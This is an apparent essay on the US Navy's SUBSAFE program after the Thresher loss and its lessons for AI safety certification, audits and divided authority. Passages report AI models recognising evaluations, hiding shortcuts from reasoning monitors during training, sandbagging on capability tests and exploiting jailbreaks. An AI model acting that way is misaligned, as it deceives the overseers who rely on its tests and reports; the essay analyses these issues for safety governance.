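# SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, as a model for AI safety

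## The loss of USS Thresher and the program it produced

SUBSAFE, the Submarine Safety Program, is the US Navy's system for certifying that a submarine will keep water out and that the crew can recover if water gets in. The Navy created it in 1963, after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Its rules cover design, the purchase of materials, construction, and every later repair of the parts that matter for flooding. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

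That record is why the program turns up in writing about AI risk, though few authors discuss it by name. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit comparison in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, which compares how practitioners decide that something is safe enough in submarines, nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and finance. A deterministic analysis checks whether a system survives each of a short list of severe failures. A probabilistic analysis tries to list all the credible ways things could go wrong and estimates how likely and how bad each would be. Every field in their survey mixes the two, and SUBSAFE, by their account, is close to the deterministic end. They want the same mixture for AI but think the deterministic half is mostly out of reach for now, because nobody designs a large model part by part. An optimization procedure fits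 its internal structure to data, so engineers have no blueprint to check it against.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Why We Study Accidents* (2020) cites SUBSAFE as relevant to complex military systems in general. It focuses on navies that network their ships and add uncrewed vessels, not on AI as such.

Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, has also cited the program, but he doubts that it transfers. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) treats American submariners as a high-reliability organization, meaning one that routinely runs dangerous systems with few accidents, but calls it "questionable" whether autonomous weapons could be managed the same way. Submariners are unusual even within the US military, Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and he thinks it would be "effectively impossible" to hold many services in many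 countries to the SUBSAFE standard. His objection concerns institutions more than machines. According to the blogger kylrth's reading notes on Scharre's 2018 book, *Army of none*, the book returns to the program. The notes also record a link between SUBSAFE and the Navy's Aegis, a highly automated weapon system.

### The dive of 10 April 1963

Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving submarines. She had just spent nearly nine months in Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for work the yard had planned to finish in six. On the morning of 10 April, about 200 miles off the northeastern coast, she began a slow descent toward her test depth of 1,300 feet, circling beneath the rescue ship Skylark and stopping every 100 feet to check her systems. At about 9:13 Skylark picked up a partly garbled message over the underwater telephone, reporting minor difficulties, an upward angle and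 an attempt to blow the ballast tanks. Five minutes later Skylark detected a noise characteristic of a collapsing hull.

A court of inquiry had to reconstruct the rest from witnesses, tests and the boat's history. The fullest short version of the Navy's account is the testimony that Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave to Congress. Captain Martin, who piloted the bathyscaphe Trieste during the search for the wreck, quotes the court's own opinions. Together they give this sequence:

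1. A silver-brazed joint in a seawater pipe in the engine room failed. The court put the opening at between 2 and 5 inches.
2. The crew could not get to the equipment that would have stopped the flooding.
3. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down automatically, and the boat lost propulsion.
4. The crew tried to blow the main ballast tanks, which means forcing compressed air into them to drive the water out. Air cools as it expands, the air in the system was damp, and ice blocked the piping.
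5. The boat grew heavier, sank past the depth her hull could bear, and imploded. The wreck lies at 8,400 feet.

The court of inquiry tested parts of this account. Its technicians sprayed a piece of electronic equipment with a jet of water at test-depth pressure, which produced, in Martin's summary, tremendous force, spray, fog and noise. They also blew the ballast tanks on Thresher's sister ship Tinosa at the surface, and the strainers in the air system froze within 30 seconds.

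The court estimated that about six minutes passed between the reactor shutdown and the boat passing crush depth. In a dockside drill before Thresher sailed, the watch had needed 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak. The standing procedure after a reactor shutdown made matters worse by requiring operators to close off the steam system, which gave up the energy still left in the plant. The court thought that if the main turbines had kept turning for longer, Thresher could have surfaced despite a rupture in almost any pipe aboard.

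### Did flooding come first?

The court called flooding the "most probable" cause and listed shock damage, a burst hose, a faulty casting and a minor hull failure as possible sources besides a bad joint. It also warned that conjecture might "become accepted as fact". Something like that has happened in an April 2025 article from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which now runs SUBSAFE. The article says the Navy established that uncontrolled flooding sank the boat, although a Navy news item on DVIDS, the military's media service, keeps the court's qualifier.

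The main challenge came in 2013 from Bruce Rule, who had been the lead acoustic analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence for over 42 years. He worked from recordings by SOSUS, the Navy's underwater listening network. The recordings were highly classified in 1963, and the Navy kept them out of the court's open sessions and the congressional hearings. Rule concluded that the electrical supply to the reactor's main coolant pumps became unstable and failed at 9:11, which shut down the reactor. In his account, ice then stopped the ballast blow, and the boat sank intact until she imploded at about 2,400 feet. The recordings contain no sound of flooding. Skylark's crew reported none either, even though they could still talk to Thresher when she was deep enough for a small leak to make a deafening roar. Thresher's previous commander testified that he would not have called flooding, even from a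 small pipe, a minor problem.

Most of the court of inquiry's records stayed closed until James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for them. A federal court ordered their release in February 2020, and the first batch came out that September. Outsiders could then check the court of inquiry's reasoning against its evidence, but there is still no agreement on the cause, and the Navy has not changed its account.

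Some testimony supports the Navy's account. In NavSource's *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a collection of memories from around the fiftieth anniversary, the retired submarine commander Zeb Alford remembers hearing a tape on which Thresher's captain reported "flooding in the engine room". None of the usual accounts of the messages contains those words, and a memory half a century old is weak evidence against them. Another contributor, Russell Preble, watched the court's water-jet test in a dry dock and remembers thinking that nobody could have heard an order over the noise. If anything, Preble's recollection supports Rule, because such noise would make a calm telephone message from a flooding boat harder to explain.

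The order of events is still uncertain, and the case that flooding came first looks weaker than the Navy's recent wording suggests. In both versions, the reactor shutdown cut off propulsion, and the ballast system froze when the crew needed it. The joints were in bad condition whether or not one of them started the disaster.

### Three thousand joints

To silver-braze a pipe, a worker melts a silver alloy into the gap between the pipe and its fitting. Martin writes that silver brazing was the best technology available when Thresher was built, but that its failures were already well known. In November 1960 a joint gave way on USS Barbel near test depth, and the boat took on an estimated 18 tons of water in the three minutes it needed to surface. A one-inch line failed on Thresher in May 1961. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* reports that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the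 Navy's nuclear propulsion program, then required welded pipe in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater, while the non-nuclear piping in the same hull stayed at a lower standard.

According to Sullivan, Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the yard, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 percent substandard. The Navy called this testing "not-to-delay vessel", meaning that inspectors could test as long as they did not hold up the ship. In a court transcript the Navy has since released, a Captain Guerry testified that the yard had used only one team on the older joints.

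About 20 of the 145 tested joints, or 14 percent, were substandard. If the same rate held across all 3,000 joints, about 420 were substandard, including roughly 400 of the 2,855 that nobody had tested. The sample was small, so even if the inspectors had picked joints at random, the 95 percent margin would put the total anywhere from about 250 to about 600. In fact, they tested the joints that the schedule allowed. The total number of joints is also uncertain. Martin counts an estimated 3,000 in the reactor plant and another 5,000 in other critical systems, which at the same rate would mean more than 1,100 substandard joints, though he may be counting joints that Sullivan leaves out.

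A joint could be substandard without being about to burst. The yard judged that most of the joints it had flagged did not need repair, and Thresher had already been to test depth about 40 times. But most of those dives presumably came before late June 1962, when the Navy set off underwater explosions near her to test her resistance to shock, shortly before she entered the yard. The dives are therefore poor evidence about the condition of her joints on her final voyage. Thresher was not the only submarine with substandard joints. Electric Boat later X-rayed every brazed joint on the missile submarine Abraham Lincoln, and Dick Vopelak, who served aboard her, recalls in the NavSource collection that it was "sobering" to see how many failed.

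Thresher sailed even though the shipyard already had the 14 percent figure. The investigators asked whether anyone had worked out the full extent of the problem and why the boat had been allowed to sail without a fix. They found that records of the work done on her, and of critical materials and processes, were incomplete or missing. Without those records, the only way to tell the sound joints from the bad ones was to test them all.

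According to Sullivan, specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures were all deficient. EB Landing's *K. Graney Podcast* (2023), from the submarine builder Electric Boat, adds inadequate training, poor communication, missing approvals and schedule pressure. The court attributed the shortcomings to rapid changes in materials and workmanship and to "the accelerated pace of the submarine program", and wrote that no individual was to blame for them. Rear Admiral Brockett, who then headed the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's shipbuilding office, similarly told a congressional committee that the Navy had pushed its submarines' offensive and defensive capabilities too far and too fast, and that safety had not kept up. But Rickover told the same committee that unless you can point to the man responsible when something goes wrong, "you have never had anyone really responsible."

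### Founding and scope

The Navy immediately restricted the diving depth of all its submarines. It set up SUBSAFE on 3 June 1963, 54 days after the loss and two days before the court of inquiry closed, so the program began before there was an official cause to design it around. The formal certification criterion followed on 20 December. Navy accounts differ because some use the June date and others the December one. Rear Admiral David Duryea, quoted in The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013), said the Navy developed the program within two months, while *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008) gives the December date.

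Navy sources indicate that the program came from the Bureau of Ships, although some accounts say Rickover gathered his staff and ordered them to design it. Martin reports that Brockett and the Bureau set up the Submarine Safety Task Group to carry out the recommendations of the court and of a separate board that reviewed Thresher's design. Sullivan traces the December criterion to a Bureau of Ships letter. Rickover did appear before the congressional committee that summer, but the new instruction he had issued was about operating reactors.

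The task group began with sixteen categories of work, including seawater systems, high-pressure air, the protection of electrical equipment and the certification of boats for sea trials. Some changes were drastic. Clifton Snow, another NavSource contributor, recalls that the builders of USS Flasher cut her in two and added a 13-foot section to hold more compressed air. A New London newspaper reported in June 1963 that officials expected a five-month delay for the missile submarines then under construction. The Navy accepted the delay even though it was the middle of the Cold War. Over the next 11 years, it changed the criterion 37 times, then put the requirements into a single manual in 1974.

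*Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) states that the program aims to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will stay intact, preventing flooding, and that the systems the crew would need to control flooding and recover from it will work. The phrase means high, justified confidence, not a guarantee or a calculated probability. A nuclear regulator may ask how often per year a reactor core is likely to be damaged, but SUBSAFE does not estimate how likely a submarine is to be lost. Instead, the Navy grants or withholds a certificate based on verifiable records.

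SUBSAFE covers only what is needed to bring the crew home. Other safety programs cover fire, weapons, the reactor and the boat's ability to carry out its mission. Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE "does not spread or dilute its focus". Such rigor takes money and time, and the people who must provide them accept it more readily when its scope is limited. Writers who use SUBSAFE as a model sometimes overlook this limit. Touzet and colleagues, for instance, give onboard fires as an example of the hazards its engineers analyze, but fire safety is outside the program.

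Thresher's last minutes show the drawback of SUBSAFE's narrow scope. In the court's account, the reactor shutdown and the procedure that kept the crew from using the remaining steam contributed as much to the loss as the leak did, and Rickover's organization was responsible for fixing both. If Rule is right that the trouble began in the power supply to the coolant pumps, SUBSAFE as the Navy designed it would probably not have prevented the first failure, though it would have given the crew a working ballast system.

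## Certification by verifiable evidence, and whether an AI model could meet it

The Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything inside a submarine's SUBSAFE boundary. The boundary covers the structures, systems and components that keep the sea out or help the crew recover from flooding.

### One pipe joint and its records

The joint first appears in a drawing. NASA (2002), which studied the program for ideas it could use in human spaceflight, reported that NAVSEA's engineering directorate owns the technical requirements behind such drawings. A program manager who wants to depart from them must ask the directorate. The Navy keeps the design record, which includes drawings, system diagrams and books that map the SUBSAFE boundary, current for the life of the submarine, so a shipyard that opens the pipe twenty years later knows what should be there.

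The contract to buy the metal must include the relevant requirements, and inspectors check the pipe and fitting on arrival. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, their checks include a full quantitative analysis of material for use inside the boundary. The yard marks the material and controls its storage and handling. Before installing it, a worker can look up the markings in a database to confirm that it is certified stock. The resulting record links the pipe in the submarine to a particular batch of metal and that batch's test results.

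Fabrication produces records about people and tools as well as about the joint. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes these records in *SUBSAFE*, a chapter of her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. Each welder must train and formally qualify in the specific welding procedure for the job. Pressure gauges, temperature sensors and torque wrenches must be in a calibration program. A related US military standard for facilities, *UFC 4-390-01*, requires the fabricator to be able to trace each joint record to the actual joint.

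Then the yard tests the work. Inspectors can X-ray a joint or use magnetic particles to look for cracks without damaging it. The yard tests whole systems for strength and operation, and also tests representative samples of some components to destruction. The people responsible record the measurements and sign for them.

An auditor can later pick a single joint and ask who made it, who inspected it, what qualifications they had, who witnessed the tests and where the metal came from. Construction takes about five years, and an admiral grants the first certificate near the end.

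### No record, no certificate

SUBSAFE certification requires records that the Navy calls objective quality evidence. Leveson defines the term as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, in numbers or in words, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify. Without this evidence, the Navy has no basis for certifying work such as a weld, no matter who did it or how well.

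This rule follows from what happened with Thresher's poorly documented joints, but it has weaknesses. People can fake records, as staff at one of the Navy's steel suppliers did for years, and a complete set of honest records shows only that the submarine meets the requirements, which may be wrong.

Leveson's reason for keeping probabilistic risk assessment out of certification is that it "usually cannot be verified". Touzet and colleagues, who cite her, drop the "usually", but some estimates can be verified. Engineers can check an estimate about a common failure by counting failures, just as they can check an X-ray by taking another one. Rare failures don't happen often enough for that. Suppose an analyst estimates that a joint has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting in a given year. On a submarine with 3,000 such joints, the Navy would expect to wait about 330 years for a single burst,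 and one burst would be little evidence of whether the estimate was right.

People in the program still consider likelihood. NASA saw no significant use of full probabilistic risk assessment, but engineers at Electric Boat drew fault trees, predicted failure rates for electronic parts and human operators, and sorted hazards on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and consequence. These estimates can guide a design, but they cannot replace a missing weld record.

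Leaving probability out of certification can make cascading failures harder to predict. Touzet and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Deterministic analysis had struggled to predict cascades of this kind, but probabilistic methods could model them. Thresher's loss was also a cascade, whichever account of it is right.

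### Keeping the certificate

Later repairs could invalidate a part's certification, so the Navy puts any work that might change a certified part under re-entry control. If a yard has to cut out the joint to reach a valve, someone must first authorize and plan the work. The workers follow written instructions and sign for what they did. A person independent of the job checks that the documents are complete, and reviewers check the test results. The yard can close the re-entry only when every certification is complete and correct, so that the disturbed area returns to its fully certified condition.

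Parts also deteriorate when nobody touches them. The Navy therefore inspects and tests critical items at set intervals, under a program it first developed in 1969 to keep USS Queenfish operating for an extra year. If a submarine does not meet these requirements, the Navy can forbid it to dive. According to NASA, however, NAVSEA can accept a departure from the specification on a submarine already in service after careful technical analysis, and may limit the boat's depth or speed until a yard fixes the problem.

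An AI developer could copy much of this now. It could record which data went into a model and who ran each evaluation, on which version and with what result. It could also require new signatures whenever someone retrained the model or gave it new tools. Defining the disturbed area is harder. A welder who replaces a joint disturbs that joint and the metal around it, but fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) can change numbers throughout the model, and nobody knows how to mark off a part that is still certified. Strict re-entry control for AI would therefore mean repeating every test after every update.

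### The case for verifiable AI

Touzet and colleagues want a standard like SUBSAFE's for the most severe AI risks. They think these risks are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should require deterministic safety proofs for them, in line with practice in other industries.

Current models cannot supply such proofs, for several reasons given in the paper. A general-purpose model can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can write a complete and stable list of accidents to test against. Models can also find ways around a rule, so even a well-defined limit may not hold. Nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of an AI system. Touzet and colleagues conclude that urgent investment is needed in provably safe AI architectures and in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside existing models.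 They add that evaluations may no longer be able to measure the models dangerous enough to need hard guarantees.

The case for more research is good, but submarine safety does not support the demand for zero risk. A SUBSAFE certificate means a boat has met a list of requirements, not that it has no chance of flooding. A deterministic analysis can establish that a system survives a given list of accidents, but an unlisted accident can still destroy it. An AI developer who had to prove that catastrophe was impossible would face a stricter standard than any submarine has met.

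One of their examples is also weaker than it looks. To show that submarine engineers use probability for technologies with no track record, they cite *Fire Safety Risk Analysis of Conventional Submarines* (Depetro, Gamble and Moinuddin, 2021), which assesses the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries. But SUBSAFE does not cover fire, and the paper is about diesel-electric submarines, with Australia's future fleet in mind. Depetro and colleagues mention SUBSAFE in passing, when explaining why old accident statistics may not describe modern boats. Their reference list includes a US Navy firefighting manual and the Pentagon's general system-safety standard, but no SUBSAFE document. The methods NASA saw at Electric Boat are better evidence that submarine engineers use probability in this way.

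### Can anyone write the specification?

Proving a system safe requires first writing down what counts as safe and where the system will operate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody can currently do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do roughly all human intellectual work. Byrnes was formerly a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. His February 2026 post, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, discusses such engineering in general and does not mention SUBSAFE.

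Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam, whom he identifies as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam wrote on Twitter that people worried about AI catastrophe had made "one of the dumbest mistakes" by rejecting safety practices from other engineering fields. In 2022 he called for a real specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out for each area of use how a system should behave and how much error is tolerable.

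Byrnes does not object to the practices themselves. He says they work because engineers know exactly what a device should do and what temperatures, loads and attacks it must withstand, and understand it well enough to calculate the performance of the whole from the tolerances of the parts. They design tests to yield many measurements instead of just a pass or fail, and compare those measurements with their predictions. A mismatch can expose a problem that nobody had thought of. Some of his colleagues built an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's corona, and it worked the first time even though they could not test it there beforehand.

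He then asks what the specification would be for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written down how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Such an AI would be valuable because nobody could list the right actions in advance. Its environment would also be unknown, because other AIs would be changing the world at the same time. And nobody understands such a system well enough to predict its behavior from its parts.

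A good reply is that nobody needs to specify how to run the company, only what the AI must never do, such as break the law. SUBSAFE lends this some support, because the Navy can certify a boat without specifying how a captain should carry out a mission. One commenter on the post suggested something similar using Leveson's own methods, in which engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the system states that could lead to them.

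Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to engineer "don't break the law" either. A smart enough AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit instead, a single line reading "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a long list. In both cases, engineers still need a reason to believe that the AI will comply, which a longer list does not provide.

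He is right about prohibitions that depend on the AI's own motives. His argument is weaker where something outside the AI can block the outcome. For example, a bank's software can refuse transfers above a limit whatever the AI is trying to do. But an AI with enough freedom to run a company could do harm in ways that no such limit covers. Engineers can turn "no flooding" into requirements for pipe thickness, weld quality and valves because they understand the physics connecting these to flooding, but nobody knows how to turn "no catastrophe" into requirements for the numbers inside a model.

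Byrnes also considers whether developers can test AI as it gradually improves and fix whatever goes wrong. This works if the tests resemble real use, but he expects a severe distribution shift, meaning that the conditions in which people use a system will differ greatly from those in which they tested it. No safe test can reproduce a world in which millions of very capable AIs have a real opportunity to take power. In the comments, he compares the problem to a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and then fails in the cold rain.

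Submarines have much less of this problem. During sea trials the Navy takes a new boat through its operating range in small steps, so the last tests happen in the same sea where the boat will serve. These tests are still dangerous: Thresher sank during one, and the Navy now wants the evidence in order before a boat sails. The gap between testing and use is also smaller for an AI model with a narrow job and little access than for the autonomous company founder in Byrnes's example, though it grows as developers give models longer tasks and more freedom.

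Despite all this, Byrnes calls the practices of high-reliability engineering "the bare minimum" for getting a new system right the first time. He thinks a specification for AGI would probably have to describe its motivation or disposition rather than its actions, and says he does not know how to write one. He and Touzet and colleagues therefore agree on what is missing, and Achiam's proposal, a long and detailed specification, would not supply it.

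### Evidence about steel and evidence about models

Evidence about a model is better than evidence about steel in one respect. Copies of a model can be exactly identical, whereas each weld is made separately and even pipes from the same batch differ slightly. A developer can confirm that two copies match by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files. Developers can also log their tests so that others can rerun them. A record that a specific version of a model refused 98 of 100 specific requests qualifies as objective quality evidence.

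Testing a model on 100 requests reveals little about how it will respond to the 101st. Metallurgists can infer a lot about a plate from a sample cut from it because they know how strength varies with temperature and load. No comparable theory predicts a model's response to a new request from its responses to earlier ones. As Byrnes points out, developers have worked for years on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and nobody has yet built a language model that is immune to them.

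A model, unlike steel, might also behave differently because someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for guessing. Those models are now old, and recognizing a test when asked is different from acting on that knowledge unprompted. Still, a developer, unlike a shipyard certifying a pipe, has to show that a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test.

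Training can also make the evidence misleading. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like a big improvement to anyone who checked only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

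Engineers can get firmer evidence about the ordinary software around a model. The Navy faced a milder version of this problem with the Virginia class, the first submarines to rely mainly on computers for steering. NASA reports that the Navy drew up ten rules for software affecting critical functions such as flood control and the emergency ballast blow. The overarching rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. Engineers can enforce this limit without predicting everything the software might do.

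AI is making some of this work much easier. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such a proof covers every case within its stated limits, which testing cannot do, and anyone can rerun the checker. It fits the definition of objective quality evidence at least as well as an X-ray does. But these proofs cover conventional code and properties that can be stated exactly, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a set size. No comparable proof exists for the behavior of Claude itself. A developer could use the method to verify the access controls and sandbox that confine a model, which would create something like a SUBSAFE boundary, though the model inside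 it would still be uncertified.

The main proposal for certifying the model itself is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy despite having the ability, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the closest to SUBSAFE, because developers can test what a model is able to do. But a model that recognizes the test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

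Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combine them. Touzet and colleagues warn that high confidence in the conclusion then requires extremely high confidence in every step. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each claim would need about a 99.5 percent chance. In practice the claims are rarely independent, and a model's ability to spot tests, for example, may undermine several at once.

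Touzet and colleagues also object that a safety case does not try to find every path to harm, so they want developers to build a separate risk model and use its results in the argument. They see promise in safety cases that developers keep updating as a model's abilities and the threats around it change. These updates would partly do for the argument what re-entry control does for a hull. But reviewing a safety case is harder than a Navy inspector's job of checking that the record for a joint exists and meets a written requirement. The reviewer has to decide whether an argument is convincing, and two competent reviewers could disagree about the same evidence.

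## Audits and divided authority, and their counterparts at AI companies

When competent reviewers disagree about whether something is safe, the Navy tries to keep the decision away from the people whose schedule depends on it. It splits authority over a submarine among three groups, an arrangement it calls the separation of powers or, informally, the three-legged stool.

In Leveson's account, program managers are responsible for a ship's cost, schedule and quality, but they can choose only among design options that an independent technical authority has approved. A third group, the independent safety and quality assurance authority, runs SUBSAFE and enforces compliance. Its engineers can challenge both the program managers and the technical authority. A manager who is running late and wants to use a cheaper pipe fitting therefore has to persuade engineers who gain nothing from an early delivery.

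Leveson adds that the structure works only because top management backs it. When program managers complain that SUBSAFE requirements will stop them from delivering new submarines, the requirements take precedence. The Navy also learned that the group enforcing compliance needs the same standing as the other two.

### How the Navy audits

Shipyards and contractors audit their own work, local Navy officials audit the contractors, and NAVSEA audits at every level. A ship audit examines the records for one submarine to establish that it is fit for sea trials. A facility audit examines an organization to see whether its procedures and practices meet the SUBSAFE requirements.

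A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people, about 80 percent from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from NAVSEA headquarters. The auditors from other facilities do the same kind of work as the people they audit, so they know where a yard is likely to make mistakes, and they bring good ideas back to their own facilities. The risk is that they go easy on colleagues who may audit them later.

Every finding must identify a clear violation of a written requirement, or the team has to label it an "operational improvement". This rule protects a yard from an auditor's personal preferences and stops the yard from dismissing a real finding as a matter of opinion. Auditors start by assuming that the yard complies and then try to confirm it. The yard is supposed to help them get the report right, and they are not there to assign blame. Every two years, people from the field audit NAVSEA headquarters,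 which has to fix what they find.

Problems are also reported outside audits. When a significant one comes up, such as defective material or a faulty process, NAVSEA must receive a first report within 24 hours covering what happened, the apparent cause and the immediate fix. The Navy also sends trouble reports to every organization responsible for SUBSAFE work, so that one yard can learn from another's mistake.

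SUBSAFE's leaders list their biggest challenges as ignorance, arrogance and complacency. Everyone who does SUBSAFE work at headquarters, from apprentices to admirals, trains every year, and contractors hold refresher sessions at their own sites. The training includes a video about the loss of Thresher and a review of recent problems. Admiral Walt Cantrell told Leveson that he took skeptical visitors from NASA aboard a submarine, where they picked a sailor at random and asked about SUBSAFE. The sailor, a machinist's mate, explained the whole program correctly. This is weak evidence, since it is a single story from an admiral who was proud of the program, but visitors to an AI company could easily try the same test.

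### Where the checks failed

USS Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967. The overhaul should have included SUBSAFE inspections and installation of the central valve controls and emergency blow system the Navy designed after losing Thresher. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, instead allowed a shorter overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE work. The Navy was under Cold War pressure to get submarines back to sea sooner, and SUBSAFE's own standards had added to the delays by making seawater piping and other critical parts scarce.

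Scorpion sank in May 1968, most likely because one of her own torpedoes exploded in the torpedo room, so the deferred work might not have saved her. Still, the people responsible for safety could not stop an officer who outranked all of them from deferring the work.

Until 1986 the Navy audited ships but not facilities or headquarters. That year, the people running SUBSAFE concluded that they had become complacent, assuming that follow-up audits of ships would find nothing. They also decided that the ship audits were not rigorous or complete enough. Although no certified submarine had sunk, they began auditing every level of the program, including top management, every two years.

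At about the same time, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, began faking its test results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry's director of metallurgy falsified results for 32 years. The fraud covered more than 240 productions of steel, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy. Shipbuilders use such castings in submarine hulls, and 30 submarines were affected. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" and sentenced her to 30 months in prison. The Navy has spent nearly $14 million, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, assessing the parts and the risk, and has to keep monitoring some of the parts.

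Her fraud came to light in May 2017, when an employee in the lab noticed altered test cards. The Navy's widened audits had not caught it. Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that fraud was not the cause. The company later admitted that these misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*. A rule that requires prompt reports works only if the people who write them are honest.

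Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia has had similar trouble with welds. In May 2009, according to Defense Industry Daily, an inspector there complained that a colleague was signing off on welds without looking at them. The colleague had been responsible for over 10,000 welds on eight submarines and an aircraft carrier, and about 10 percent of the submarine welds were SUBSAFE joints. The yard spent 18,906 hours reinspecting those welds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Shipyard Worker Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements* (2011) reports that one defective weld, on a submarine pipe joint, was a critical SUBSAFE weld.

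In 2016 the yard received information about another inspector. Some of the welds he had certified in the electronic record system lacked the physical markings and residue that an inspection leaves, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NNS Inspector Plead Guilty to Falsely Certifying Welds*. Other inspectors found defects in some of the welds he had passed.

Then in 2024 the yard told its staff that some welders had knowingly broken procedure. HII, the yard's parent company, thanked the shipbuilders who had turned themselves in or called the company hotline in its message *Serious and Disappointing News to Share*. The Navy identified three affected vessels and was reviewing at least 23. But the Navy judged that the bad welds were not on components that affect ship safety (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work*).

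In at least three of these four cases, workers, not Navy auditors, exposed the problem. Cases that reach the courts or the newspapers can't show how much misconduct audits prevent, or how many honest mistakes they catch. But a good forgery looks like a genuine record, and an auditor who assumes compliance has little reason to doubt it. Independent tests of the same steel could have exposed the metallurgist years earlier.

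### Who can stop an AI model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is a useful comparison because it describes who makes each decision. Under version 3.4 (July 2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or deployment.

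The Responsible Scaling Officer does work that the Navy would divide among all three legs of the stool. The officer proposes policy changes, approves decisions about models, oversees compliance and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The board must approve policy changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of the company's directors. But the board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Their approval is necessary only when the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

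Anthropic also writes the thresholds that trigger stronger precautions, whereas a shipyard can argue about whether a weld meets a requirement but cannot redefine the requirement. Anthropic has issued five versions of the policy since February 2026. The Navy also revised its own criterion often in SUBSAFE's early years, so frequent revision is not a bad sign in itself. But nobody knows how to define some of the thresholds precisely. Anthropic says the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

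Until February, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, explain that the company has dropped this language and turned some of its former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic justifies the change in version 3.1 of the policy (April 2026) by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to delay when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures.

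Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably because the old policy had an escape clause and they doubted that the company would ever have paused. They think being honest about this is better than making a promise the company would not keep, and they are probably right about that. But the Navy faced a similar choice after the loss of Scorpion, when it had failed to hold to its own rule under pressure from a rival, and it chose to reaffirm the rule.

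### Who checks the company

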